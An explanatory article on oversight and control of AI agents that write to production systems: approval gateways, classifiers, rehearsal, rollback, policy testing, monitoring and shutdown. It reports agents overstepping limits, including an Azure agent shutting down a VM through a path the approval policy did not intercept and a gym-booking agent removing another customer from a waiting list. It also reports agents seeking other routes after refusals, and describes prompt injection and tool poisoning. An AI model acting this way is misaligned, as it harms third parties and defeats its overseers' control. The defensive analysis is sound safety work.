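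The researchers in the study made sure the consequence statements were correct, but a working system has to produce them itself. Hossain and colleagues' monitor builds its statements from a record of actual tool calls, never from the agent's own account, and it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. The "reason" field in Podala Narasimha's design therefore calls for caution, since a hijacked agent can write a persuasive reason. The screen could at least label the reason as the agent's claim and show it separately from the recorded facts.

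*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that prompts should also show how recoverable an action is. The prompt for restarting prod-api would then show the engineer the expected downtime, the memory readings behind the request, and a note that a restart deletes no stored data.

### Binding the approval to one call

In Podala Narasimha's design, an approval applies to one call and then expires. The gateway hashes the tool and its arguments and attaches the approval to that hash. If the agent then changes the service name or the number of copies, the hash no longer matches and the approval doesn't apply. Without this check, an agent could get approval for a harmless call and use it for a different one.

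Approvals need to expire because circumstances can change even when the call does not. A restart that makes sense at 3:50 a.m. may interrupt a recovered service an hour later. The hash covers only what is in the call. If an engineer approves "python3 setup.py" and the agent then edits the script, the command and its hash stay the same. An approval for generated code therefore has to cover the code's contents too.

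IETF's *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), a draft specification, goes further by having the approver verify their identity and then sign the exact action. Another organisation could check that signature without relying on the agent's operator. This would help a bank or supplier that needs to know a person approved a payment.

A company also has to decide who may approve an agent's actions. In Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, users with the operator role can manage the agent's shared settings, but only administrators can approve actions that need high privileges.

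### Budgets and circuit breakers

Checks on single calls can miss harm that comes from repetition. If the repair agent keeps restarting a service when the fault is in a database, every restart may be a permitted call, and a tired engineer may approve each one. Podala Narasimha handles this with budgets and circuit breakers.

A budget limits how much an agent can do in a session or a period, such as the number of changes it can make to one object. A circuit breaker stops the agent's changes when they appear not to be working and hands the incident to a person. In his design, it trips after repeated failed repairs of the same object, after repeated policy refusals, or when a change does not improve the signal that triggered the alert. The last condition could end the restart loop early, because the error rate would stay high after the first restart. The system must wait long enough to see a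 repair's effect, and a company would have to choose that delay for each kind of repair.

A system should limit how many refusals an agent can receive, because agents often look for another route. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent continued with a different approach, and the practitioner could not tell whether it still respected the boundary. Claude Code's automatic approval mode falls back to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. When the agent runs without a user interface, the process ends instead, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

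### The dispute over approving every write

Microsoft says its current production rule for Azure SRE Agent lets reads run, holds every write for approval and blocks deletes. Its engineers consider the rule safe but crude, because it treats restarting a test machine the same as shutting down a critical one. They want to reserve human review for consequences the system cannot limit by itself.

The agent's premature shutdown of the virtual machine prompted their rethinking. The agent was supposed to complete five safety checks first, but the logging service became unavailable after the third. It matched the situation to a remembered case in which shutting down had been safe, and went ahead through a path that the approval policy did not intercept. This was partly a failure to apply the approval rule, so it supports widening the rule's coverage as much as refining the rule itself. But it also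 showed that the safety of an action can depend on evidence that the command does not contain.

Microsoft is therefore building a risk guard, separate from the agent's own reasoning, that scores three things:

- the operation, such as a restart or a shutdown
- the target, such as a disposable test machine or one that production depends on
- the evidence, including whether it is current and whether anything corroborates it

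Low-risk actions with good evidence would run unattended, while actions on critical targets or with missing evidence would wait for a person to review them. Microsoft calls this the least settled part of its design and has published no error rates for it.

The strongest argument for something like the guard is that people approve almost every request. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone does not show carelessness. *Let the Agent Do It?* attributes repeated approval partly to habit, fatigue and pressure to deliver, and warns against treating it as a sign of trust.

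Anthropic also ran a more direct test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the company's research vendor replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue made things worse, but most testers missed the danger even when they were fresh. They had nothing of their own at stake in the test environment, so an engineer responsible for a live payments service might do better, but no published study has measured this.

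Fewer approval prompts do not guarantee better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent. One group reviewed every action. Another set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of consequence. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the group using them blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the agent's overreach. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and someone had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through. The tasks were everyday ones such as email and shopping, but a company that sets every rule to "ask" could get the same result.

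### How often automatic approval is wrong

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a classifier, a model that decides whether each action may run. Read-only tools and edits within the project skip the classifier. For other actions, a fast filter that errs towards blocking runs first, and a slower reasoning stage then examines whatever the filter flagged. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot argue for a bad action, and withholds the tools' output so that injected text cannot reach the classifier.

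| Test of the classifier | Size | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% wrongly |
| Real actions that exceeded the user's request | 52 | Missed 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to send data out | 1,000 | Missed 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands from the study of paid testers | 1,053 | Missed 11% |
| Synthetic attacks from the safety company Apollo Research, after improvements | Not given | Missed 7% |

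The second row matters most for a repair agent because it covers actions that a real agent attempted while trying to help, but it is also the smallest sample. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented. For example, a request to "clean up" a pull request does not authorise overwriting its history.

In the tester study, the classifier did far better than the people. It blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked only 6 that it allowed. Having those testers review the commands it allowed would therefore have caught only 6 of its 116 misses. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions. Users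 had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Anthropic sells the product and so has an interest in these results, but its engineers write that auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". The company repeated this advice when it made auto mode the default in August 2026. The figures are evidence that automatic approval is better than inattentive human approval for a coding agent's routine commands, but they provide little evidence about whether a classifier could decide when to restart a payments service.

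Such a decision depends on evidence, which Anthropic's classifier does not see. If the agent names a job to cancel, the classifier cannot tell whether the name came from a query or the agent invented it. Anthropic accepts this limitation because withholding the evidence helps the classifier resist injection. Microsoft's guard is meant to judge the evidence, but much of a repair agent's evidence comes from logs that outsiders can influence. The guard could query the monitoring system directly instead of relying on the agent's account, but an attacker who can falsify the metrics would still mislead it.

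Until there are published results for such a guard, Microsoft's crude rule is the better default for production writes. It works only if approvers actually review the requests. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that when people approve as a formality, an agent has more autonomy than the company's policy states. It recommends recording how long approvers take and how often they edit or reject requests. It also recommends planting requests that contain a material error and blocking the action before it takes effect. For a repair agent, the planted request could be a restart of the wrong service. If the on-call engineers keep approving such requests, the company should treat the agent as writing to production unsupervised.

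## Rehearsing writes and making them reversible

Approvers miss dangerous requests, and a permitted change can still be wrong. A company can rely less on approval if it first tests the change outside production and prepares a way to undo it. Both precautions work well for files and databases, but much less well once a customer or another company's system has received something.

### Trying a change before production

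A dry run sends a change to the target system to find out what would happen, without making the change. Kubernetes puts a server-side dry run through the same permission checks, validation and admission rules as a real request, then returns the configuration it would have stored. This would show that a rule forbids scaling the checkout service to zero, but not that a permitted memory limit is too low for the service, because no program runs with that limit during the dry run.

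Other dry runs check less. Terraform, a tool that creates cloud resources from written configuration, lists what it would create, change or destroy, but the cloud provider may still refuse the change for lack of permission or quota. The dry-run option for Amazon's virtual machines checks only whether the caller has permission. So an approver who sees "dry run succeeded" needs to know which tool produced it. Kubernetes requires write permission even for a dry run, so an agent that can rehearse a change can also make it, unless the tool gateway forces the dry-run setting on.

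An engineer can rehearse a database update by running it inside a transaction (a group of statements that take effect together or not at all), counting the affected rows and then canceling the transaction. The rehearsal uses current data and real permissions, but it may lock rows that customers need while it runs.

A staging copy runs the whole application, so a team can use it to check whether a service still works after a change. A preview environment is a temporary version that a deployment pipeline builds for one pull request and removes afterwards. Both should connect to test versions of outside services, because a rehearsal connected to the real mail or payment service will email or charge real people.

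| Method | What it reproduces | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Dry run | The target system's checks on the exact request, often with real permissions and current data | Everything after the system accepts the change, including the effect on live traffic and outside services |
| Staging copy | The whole application in operation | Live traffic, recent data, production permissions and real outside services |
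| Preview environment | The application with one proposed change | The same as staging, and often any realistic amount of data |
| Database branch | Production's tables and rows at the moment of branching | Later writes, live queries, the surrounding application and outside services |

The Five Eyes guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommends testing an agent's behaviour in a sandbox before deployment. *POLAR* (2026), which proposes a way to score how reversible an agent's actions are, cites ToolEmu as an example of such testing. ToolEmu emulates the tools, so the agent can try calls to services that have no test version. But an agent chooses its commands afresh on each run, so it may not issue the same commands in production that worked in staging. Once a rehearsal succeeds, applying the recorded change is safer than asking the agent to repeat the task.

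### Database branches

Staging environments often rely on old or invented test data, a weakness that database branches address. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) defines a branch as a named, isolated database state that starts from a parent and can change independently. The branch and its parent share unchanged data, and the database copies a piece only when someone modifies it. This method, called copy-on-write, avoids duplicating a large database for every test.

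In their example, an agent adds loyalty tiers to a customer table. It creates a branch and adds an empty "tier" column, then creates a second branch from the first and fills in the column from each customer's payment history. Test queries show that almost every customer is in the lowest tier, so the agent creates a third branch from the first and tries new thresholds. When the tests pass, the agent merges the third branch into the main database and deletes the others, so customers never see the bad thresholds.

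The merge is a production write, so it needs the same checks and approval as any other. Some products cannot merge branches, so an engineer has to run the tested change on the live database. The main database keeps accepting orders and payments while the agent works, so the branch can fall out of date. *Zeta-Lite* (2026), a database that runs in a web browser, lets an agent "rebase" a long-lived branch onto the latest main version before merging. Ang and colleagues' benchmark leaves this problem out because it assumes that nobody else is using the database.

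Even with that simplification, none of the systems they tested supported agents' workloads at scale. Neon ran queries on a branch with almost no slowdown, but took 25 times as long as its competitor Dolt to create a branch and 1,500 times as long to switch between branches. Dolt created and switched branches almost instantly, but its reads became 5 to 4,000 times slower as branches and changes accumulated. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) reports results from the same benchmark and adds that many systems took seconds or minutes to allocate a branch.

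These results matter most for agents that explore hundreds or thousands of alternatives. An agent rehearsing one migration needs only a few branches and can wait a minute for each. Demand for branches may grow, though. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025) reports that agents at Neon created 20 times as many branches as people did and performed 50 times as many rollbacks.

A branch of production contains real customer data, so it needs the same protection against leaks as the original. The agent also needs a credential that works only on the branch.

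### Record, act, check, then commit or restore

A snapshot is a record of a system's state at one moment. Transactional execution uses snapshots to treat an agent's command somewhat like a database transaction:

1. Record the current state.
2. Run the command.
3. Check the result.
4. If the check passes, commit by keeping the new state. Otherwise, restore the recorded one.

Yan (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, built a prototype that undoes an agent's file changes when a command fails. A policy engine blocks destructive commands such as "rm -rf /" and lets read-only ones such as "ls" run without a snapshot. Before any other command, such as a package installation, the prototype takes a snapshot of the whole workspace. It then runs the command and checks the exit code, a number that indicates success or failure. If the code is zero, which means success, the prototype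 discards the snapshot. Otherwise, it restores the workspace from the snapshot.

Yan tested the prototype with a very small language model (about 26 million parameters) and a 250 MB Python project. The prototype correctly handled all 20 attempts in each of four categories: read-only commands, destructive commands, failed changes and valid changes. It increased the time for a package installation from 4.69 seconds to 6.51. Yan reports the overhead as 14.5%, but those two times give about 39%. Copying the workspace took most of the extra 1.82 seconds, so a larger project would take longer.

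The exit code is a weak check because a command that deletes the wrong customer's files can still finish successfully. The prototype then discards the only copy from which it could restore them. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) sets a stricter condition, under which an agent's work commits only if it meets the task's requirements and preserves every rule that the data must obey. For a repair agent, the check could measure whether the service has recovered. According to *POLAR*, the STRATUS system measures the severity of the fault to decide whether to keep a group of repairs, and its "Undo Agent" keeps a stack of executed actions to reverse.

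Restoring files alone can also leave a running program's memory inconsistent with the disk. The program may still hold the contents of a file that the restore removed. *DeltaBox* therefore restores files and process memory together. It relies on little changing between an agent's steps. In the coding tasks its developers analysed, the average step changed 12.2% of process memory and about 0.005% of the file data.

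To save the files, DeltaBox freezes the filesystem layer that holds recent changes and puts an empty, writable layer on top. To restore them, it switches back to the earlier set of layers. For memory, it makes a frozen duplicate of the running process, which initially shares the original's memory. To restore that state, it starts a new process from the duplicate. It also writes a slower backup copy to storage. DeltaBox saves each state while the agent waits for the language model's next reply, but the agent has to wait for a restore to finish.

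DeltaBox saved a state in 10.83 milliseconds, entirely while the agent was already waiting for the model. Restoring one took 1.86 milliseconds on average, or 9.29 if DeltaBox had already dropped the frozen duplicate. The developers measured these times themselves on SWE-bench, a set of real software-repair tasks. Their agent searched through alternative solutions and returned to an earlier state about 28 times per task. State management took 1–2% of total running time with DeltaBox, compared with 39–51% with the other systems they tested. An operations agent that goes back once a week would gain little from this speed, but it would still benefit from having its files and memory match.

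Both systems restore only what is inside the sandbox, and DeltaBox leaves out sandbox files outside the task's own repository. Its developers write that database writes and other lasting remote changes need help from the remote service, a delay before sending, or a compensating action. Yan reaches the same conclusion about web requests and emails.

A third design keeps the agent's changes separate until a person accepts them. Sema4.ai's *Safe execution and isolation* describes an agent platform where each run starts from a snapshot of the project and saves its changes to a draft. A reviewer sees the differences file by file and can accept all, some or none of them. If someone else has changed the project in the meantime, the platform detects the conflict instead of silently overwriting their work. Accepting only some files can leave the project with a combination that nobody has tested. The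 drafts cover only project files, and emails and database writes follow separate rules.

Undoing a change to a remote system often requires information saved before the agent acts. *CoAgent* (2026) requires each tool to have a "prepare" step that saves this information. For example, before a tool deletes a database, it exports the tables and their contents so that a matching "reverse" script can reload them. The system erases the export when the agent's session commits, so recovering from an error noticed after that requires a backup.

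### Backups outside the agent's authority

If an agent's credential can delete both a database and its backups, one mistaken or hijacked session can destroy both, as happened at PocketOS. The company should therefore keep backups in a separate account, under credentials the agent cannot obtain. It also needs to prevent the agent from shortening the backups' retention period or deleting their decryption key. Some storage services can block all deletions until a set date, even by an administrator. The company should also test that it can restore from the backups, because an untested copy may be incomplete.

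How much a backup helps depends on its recovery time and its recovery point. The recovery time is how long the service stays down or degraded during the restore. The recovery point is the moment the restore returns the data to, and the company loses whatever it recorded after that. Suppose a company backs up its database at 2 a.m., an agent corrupts some records at 3 p.m., and staff notice at 4:30 p.m. Restoring the nightly backup would discard fourteen and a half hours of orders, almost all of them valid.

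Many databases can do better by replaying a log of changes up to a chosen time. Staff could return the data to 2:59 p.m. and lose about an hour and a half of changes. They could lose less by restoring to a separate branch and copying back only the damaged records, if they know which records those are. Ang and colleagues describe how an agent could help find the harmful change in a log of 1,000 transactions. It creates a branch from a known good state, replays the first half of the log and tests for the error, then keeps halving the range, which takes about ten branches in total.

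A full restore is a destructive production write because it overwrites newer data, so a person should decide whether to run it. The Five Eyes guidance also recommends being able to return a system to known-good agent behaviour. This kind of rollback, such as reinstalling last week's version of the agent, may prevent further damage, but it doesn't repair the damaged records.

### A customer record, an email and a payment

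Suppose an agent that handles subscription renewals confuses two customers with similar names and changes the wrong customer's record from a monthly to an annual plan. The customer database automatically emails that customer a confirmation. The agent then calls a payment service, which charges the customer's card $1,200. Ten minutes later, the customer complains.

| Effect | What a database rollback does | What else the company can do | What remains |
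|---|---|---|---|
| Changed plan | Restores the old plan | Re-enter valid changes made since | Any copies that other systems have already taken |
| $1,200 charge | Nothing at the payment service | Refund the charge | Two entries on the statement, a delay and possibly fees |
| Confirmation email | Nothing | Send a correction | The original email, which the customer may have read |

A refund is a compensating action, a new action that offsets an earlier one without erasing it. Database researchers described the general method in 1987 and called it a "saga". Each step of a long task has a compensating step, and if the task fails, the system runs the compensating steps in reverse order. Papers disagree on whether a refund makes a payment reversible. *CoAgent* classes payments with external emails as operations that cannot be reversed. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) accepts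 that a company can refund a charge but not unsend an email. The stricter view seems better for tiering, because a refund two days later does not help a customer whose rent payment failed in between.

The database rollback can also make the refund harder, because it erases the payment's reference number if the company stored it in the same database. The company's records then show no charge, although the customer has paid. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends linking every outside effect to the records that led to it, so that someone who finds a bad record can trace which effects need compensating. A log of those effects has to be kept outside the database to survive the rollback. Of the 435 works the survey covers, only 27 offer any rollback mechanism.

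If the charge succeeds but the payment service's reply gets lost, the agent sees an error, tries again and charges the customer twice. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of fault on 12 business workflows with two small open models. The agents completed 83.5% of tasks when nothing went wrong. When a reply went missing, they recovered correctly in 46.7% of the cases they could otherwise complete. Simply retrying duplicated an effect in 53.3% of trials.

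An idempotency key is a unique label that the agent's software attaches to both attempts, so the payment service recognises the repeat and does not charge again. On the benchmark's subscription-renewal task, keys raised correct recovery from 40% to 100%. Across all 12 workflows, duplicates fell only to 45.4%, because most of the simulated services ignored the keys. Larger commercial models showed a similar gap between completing tasks and recovering from faults, so more capable models still need support from the service.

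Nobody can recall an email once it is sent, so the best protection is to delay sending it. Mohammadi and colleagues' system, Atomix, sorts effects by whether it can reverse or postpone them. In their holiday booking example, the agent reserves the flight, hotel and car immediately, because the system can cancel them later, sometimes for a fee. When the agent sends the confirmation email, Atomix holds it and notifies the agent that the email is queued. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other reservations and discards the email.

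The developers tested this with 500 emails that should not have gone out, because the task failed or another agent's work had overtaken it. Atomix sent none. A system that relied on compensation sent 400, and one that restored a checkpoint and retried sent 200. Two other methods that hold emails back also sent none, though they needed more code for each tool. All the systems delivered the 500 valid emails. When the developers deliberately mislabelled the email tool as reversible, Atomix sent 300 of the 500 invalid emails, so the protection depends on classifying each tool correctly.

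Atomix might not have helped in the renewal example, for two reasons. First, it controls only calls that pass through it, and the customer database sends the email automatically when the plan changes. The company would have to hold back the record change, or turn off the automatic email and make it a separate step. Second, every call succeeded, but for the wrong customer, and Atomix leaves it to the company to add a check for that kind of mistake. *Cordon* (2026) describes a system that examines the whole task, including where its data came from and who authorised it, before releasing any irreversible effect. Such a check could compare the customer number in the renewal request with the one in the pending charge.

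Even with a good check, no system can release a payment and a confirmation email as a single indivisible step, because unrelated companies' services carry them out and one may succeed while the other fails. It is safer to charge the card before sending the email, since a late confirmation does less harm than a false one. Many payment services can also reserve an amount on a card and collect it later. If the company running the agent discovers a mistake before collecting, it can release the reservation instead of issuing a refund.

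### The gym waiting list

In August 2026, an agent changed another person's booking and could not reverse the change. According to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*, an Australian man named as Andrew had asked his assistant, which ran on the open-source agent software OpenClaw, to book his gym classes. The agent got around the gym's limits and booked classes months ahead. When Andrew asked whether it could move him up a waiting list, it removed the customer in first place, which moved Andrew from fourth to third. It told him it had "tested" the method on that customer and that the method had worked.

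Andrew asked the agent to undo the removal, and it replied, "Bad news – I can't add them back". The booking system did not check whether a user had the right to cancel someone else's place, but it gave the agent no way to restore one. A snapshot of Andrew's computer would not have helped, because the change was in the gym's system.

Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) calls the case Australia's first known autonomous AI hack. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also published a notice about it, based on reporting by ABC News. Andrew works for a company that sells AI products, and Information Age notes that many readers doubted his account.

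If the account is accurate, the agent's test was a live write to a stranger's booking, and the agent learned only afterwards that it could not undo it. A company can find this out earlier by checking who has the permission and the saved data to reverse each removal its agent is allowed to make. At the gym, reversing the removal would require a member of staff and a record of the queue's original order.

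## Testing the isolation and monitoring it in use

Most of the controls described so far depend on written rules, such as an allowlist of network destinations or a ban on scaling a service to zero. Software can fail to load a rule, or apply it only in some places, without showing an error. A reviewer therefore has to check which rules the agent's software has loaded and then attempt the actions they forbid.

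### Policy files that fail silently

Companies can use a file called managed-settings.json to control GitHub's Copilot coding agents, including whether developers can bypass approval prompts. According to GitHub's *Enterprise managed-settings.json is generally available* (2026), Copilot fetches the file whenever a user signs in and refreshes it hourly. For the settings it supports, the file overrides the user's own choices.

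On 25 September 2026, GitHub released a validator for this file. *Is Your AI Agent Sandbox Enforced?*, a post by the software consultancy Convective, quotes GitHub's explanation that malformed JSON (the file's text format) and unsupported settings "can prevent policies from being enforced". A missing comma could leave developers without restrictions that their company believes are in place.

A validator finds errors in the policy file, but it can't show that a particular session loaded the policy. Convective recommends starting a fresh session after every policy change and checking which rules the agent loaded.

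In Claude Code, a valid policy can go unused. According to Anthropic's *Managed settings*, a company can deliver policy from a server, through device-management software or as a file on each machine. By default, Claude Code uses the highest-ranked source that contains any policy and ignores most settings in the others, without a warning. If a security team installed a file that blocks reads of credential folders, and another team later sent out a server policy that only sets the default model, most of the file's rules would stop applying. Administrators can run /status to see which sources Claude Code used and skipped, or they can configure Claude Code to combine the sources.

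A policy may also miss some places where an agent runs. Claude Code sessions in Anthropic's cloud don't read a policy file on the developer's machine. A session left open for weeks can still be running under an old policy, and a setting that stops outdated versions from starting does not end sessions already running. GitHub (2026) describes any client outside a company's policy as a gap, so a reviewer needs a list of every place the agent can run.

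The operating system may be unable to enforce a sandbox rule. When that happens, the sandboxed shell in GitHub's Copilot app stops with an error instead of running without a sandbox (GitHub, 2026). Convective warns that some other tools continue unsandboxed. Stopping is safer for an agent that repairs production, because an engineer can still make the repair by hand. But the Copilot app's sandbox is off by default and does not cover cloud sessions or remote hosts.

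### Attempting what the rules forbid

Convective suggests having the agent try to read a denied folder, contact a blocked domain and use a credential it should not have. Each attempt should fail visibly. It also suggests scripting these tests and running them after every change, because a tool update can quietly disable a rule that worked at setup.

Roy and Narang, in *AI Agent Governance*, a November 2026 article on Docker's blog, organise their checks around four of Docker's controls:

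- network policy, which limits the destinations an agent can contact
- filesystem policy, which limits the folders it can read or change
- managed credentials, which limit the accounts it can use
- MCP access, which limits the tools it can call

A demonstration based on a bank administrator's work tests the network and filesystem controls. In an earlier walkthrough, Roy ran Claude Code in a Docker sandbox with outbound access blocked, then allowed only the endpoints the task needed. He also inspected requests to other destinations, including telemetry (usage data that software sends to its maker). One suitable test for credentials is to search the sandbox for stray keys, as Kenney and colleagues did.

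These tests have to cover the harness as well as the model. Roy and Narang recount how a researcher known as Cereblab intercepted the traffic of Grok Build, a coding agent, in July 2026. While the agent worked, its command-line program was uploading the whole repository in the background. About 5.1 GiB of a 12 GB repository had left the machine when the capture stopped. The upload included files the model had been told not to read, and turning off the "Improve the model" setting did not prevent the upload. The uploads stopped on 13 July after a change on the server.

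Cereblab planted fake secrets in a repository and found them in Grok Build's outgoing traffic. A reviewer who had only asked Grok Build to open a forbidden file could have missed this leak, because the model might have refused while the program uploaded the file anyway. Planting fake secrets can reveal a leak without exposing a real credential.

A test can also miss a broken sandbox rule if the model refuses to attempt the forbidden action. If the agent declines to read a denied folder, for example, the test doesn't show whether the filesystem control works. Running the forbidden command directly in the sandbox avoids this problem. Meng and colleagues took this approach, writing scripts to act as a fully hijacked browser agent.

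One working control can hide the failure of another. Podala Narasimha proposes testing each control in his Kubernetes design with the layers above it disabled. To test the cluster's own rule against scaling the checkout service to zero, a team would switch off the gateway's rule in a test cluster and send the request. His sample cluster rule, which does not cover the tool servers, would fail this test. If the gateway's rule were left on, the team would see a refusal and might assume that both rules worked.

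A company's own tests cover only the attacks its staff think of. At the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin in May 2026, researchers demonstrated vulnerabilities in all three coding agents they targeted: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor. Entrants had to cross a security boundary during ordinary use, and Rashidi notes that the rules excluded attacks that only manipulated the model's output or needed an unsafe mode. Some of the attacks on Claude Code and Codex used flaws the vendors already knew about.

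### Microsoft's five review questions

The failures in Azure SRE Agent changed how Microsoft reviews an agent platform. Its engineers now ask:

1. Can the agent inspect, change or bypass the software that supplies its tools, identity, policy or credentials?
2. Can the agent produce the same effect through another tool or route that avoids the intended control?
3. By which paths can sensitive data enter the agent's environment or leave the system?
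4. Can the platform trace each consequential effect to the person who requested it and the authority behind it, and show which action the agent took, on which system, with which data and on what evidence?
5. When evidence is missing, stale or ambiguous, does the operation reliably stop running unattended?

Microsoft writes that an agent was not properly guarded if the answer to any question on the list was "no". This can't apply to the questions about bypassing controls, where "no" is the safe answer. A reviewer should write down the required answer to each question before using the list.

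The question about other routes reflects a gap that Microsoft closed after finding that a blocked action was still available through another channel. To find such gaps, a reviewer has to start from the forbidden effect and try every route to it. If policy forbids the agent to restart prod-api without approval, those routes include a shell command, a deployment pipeline and any connected tool server.

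The other gap Microsoft closed involved a tool server that expanded its functions after approval. Anthropic notes that a company can inspect a locally installed tool and pin its version, but the operator of a remote tool can change it at any time. It recommends trying unreviewed remote tools on fake data first. The initial approval also needs care, since one study that Rashidi reviews found tool poisoning, such as malicious instructions in a tool's description, in 5.5% of 1,899 open-source MCP servers.

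The last question applies to the incident in which the agent shut down a virtual machine after the logging service failed partway through its safety checks. A team could repeat those conditions in staging by disabling the logging service during a repair and seeing whether the agent stops.

### When a check goes stale

The system can change between a check and the action that relies on it. Security researchers call this a time-of-check-to-time-of-use flaw. Suppose the repair agent confirms that a standby database is healthy and asks to restart the main one. The standby fails while an engineer is reading the request. The engineer approves, the arguments still match the approval, and the restart leaves neither database online. An expiry time on the approval makes this less likely, but the standby could still fail a second before the restart.

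Rashidi describes a benchmark of 66 tasks that tests agents for these flaws. Rewriting prompts, monitoring the system for changes, and combining the check and the action into one tool call together reduced the share of runs with a flaw only from 12% to 8%. Another study found the problem in ten open-source browser agents, because a web page can change after the agent plans an action but before it clicks.

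The obvious remedy is to repeat the check immediately before acting. The target system can do this most reliably. Kubernetes, for example, can refuse an update if the object has changed since the agent read it. That safeguard would not help with the standby database, because the restart request concerns a different object, so the tool that performs the restart would have to check the standby.

Permissions can go stale in the same way if an agent keeps them after finishing the subtask that required them. PORTICO, a research system that Rashidi reviews, issues temporary permissions and revokes each one when its subtask ends.

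### Linking a change to a person

After a harmful change, an investigator needs to know who made the request, which agent acted, who approved the action and what changed. No single log normally contains all of this. In Podala Narasimha's design, the records come from several places:

| Record | What it contributes | What it may lack |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway log | The agent, the user, the tool, its arguments and the decision | Whether the change took effect |
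| Approval record | The approver and the exact call approved | What happened afterwards |
| Kubernetes audit log | The account that made the change, even if the request bypassed the gateway | The person behind the request |
| Cloud provider's audit log | Use of the agent's or tool's cloud identity | The reason for the action |

A shared trace identifier connects these records. Without it, the Kubernetes log might show only that a tool server restarted prod-api, because in this design the tool server makes the call under its own account. Microsoft's list also includes the evidence behind the action. For the virtual machine, a record of that evidence would have shown that two of the five safety checks never finished.

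The agent must not be able to write to these logs. A hijacked agent could delete the records of its refused calls or invent an approval, and an agent trying to free disk space could delete the logs by mistake. The gateway, the cluster and the cloud provider should therefore create the records and store them where the agent's credentials don't work. The company can also keep the agent's own explanation, labelled as such.

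Protected logs still contain text that an attacker may have influenced. When Anthropic's staff shared a working malicious prompt in Slack to discuss a security exercise, someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. They added a unique marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked it up. A company that uses agents to analyse its logs faces the same risk.

Logs can also help detect an attack in progress. Podala Narasimha recommends recording each agent's normal behaviour and raising an alert when it uses a new kind of operation, enters a new namespace or makes unusually many calls. A burst of refused calls is a strong sign of prompt injection. Agent-Sentry, a research system that compares actions with past runs, stopped 94.3% of injections that would otherwise have succeeded on two benchmarks and let 95.1% of legitimate runs continue. At that rate, it would interrupt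 about one legitimate run in twenty, which could be harmful during an outage.

Monitoring can still miss a harmful action that looks normal. Anthropic observes that once a poisoned tool result has led an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. Anthropic therefore inspects tool results before the model reads them, although this adds a delay.

### What endpoint security tools cannot see

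Many companies install endpoint detection and response software, which monitors programs on each computer for signs of an attack. Anthropic reports that this software cannot inspect activity inside Claude Cowork's virtual machine, which appears on the host as a single process. Administrators can export Cowork's event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this differs from live monitoring.

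A sandbox can also keep out a company's own security settings. According to Anthropic, if Cowork runs entirely inside its virtual machine, as a company can require, the managed settings on the employee's device are absent there. A company that chooses this stronger sandbox could therefore lose rules that its security team had already tested on the device.

Podala Narasimha's design may have a similar gap. It uses Tetragon, a monitoring tool that works in the Linux kernel, to kill any sandboxed process that tries to open a Kubernetes token. But the sandboxes run under gVisor or Kata, where a separate kernel handles the program's file requests, so a monitor in the host's kernel may never detect the attempt. This would weaken only a backup control, since the sandbox contains no token, but a team should still attempt the forbidden read under its chosen runtime and confirm that the process dies.

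A company can put monitoring software inside the virtual machine, but code that takes control of the machine could disable it. Records from the gateway and network proxy are harder to tamper with, though they cover only what crosses the boundary. An investigator also needs the internal monitoring to find out which script ran.

### Rehearsing a shutdown

Stopping an agent's process may not stop its access. Kubernetes often restarts a process that ends, and anyone who copied the agent's credentials can continue without it. Podala Narasimha therefore recommends a single scripted action that does four things:

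- revokes or replaces the agent's identity in the cluster and the cloud
- reduces the number of running copies to zero
- blocks the agent's network traffic
- ends its sessions at the tool gateway

In his design, every action has to pass through the gateway, so revoking the identity and the gateway sessions is enough to stop new actions even if the process survives. An agent that holds cloud tokens directly is harder to stop, because a token issued before the shutdown may keep working until it expires. The team therefore needs to know how long its tokens last.

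Actions already under way may also continue. A tool server can finish a call that the gateway has forwarded, and a deployment program will apply a pull request that someone has merged. The people running the shutdown need to know how to pause those systems too.

A rehearsal shows whether the script has the permissions it needs and how long it takes to run. The team can then send a request with the old session and confirm that the gateway refuses it. Even a fast shutdown would probably have come too late to stop the deletion at PocketOS. Shutdown is more useful against an agent that keeps making smaller changes, or one whose credentials an attacker has stolen.

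### What researchers have measured

A company can test whether its own rules work, but published research is little help in predicting how much harm they will prevent. Podala Narasimha reports no measured attack rates, delays or costs for his Kubernetes framework, and his table matching controls to threats is his own assessment.

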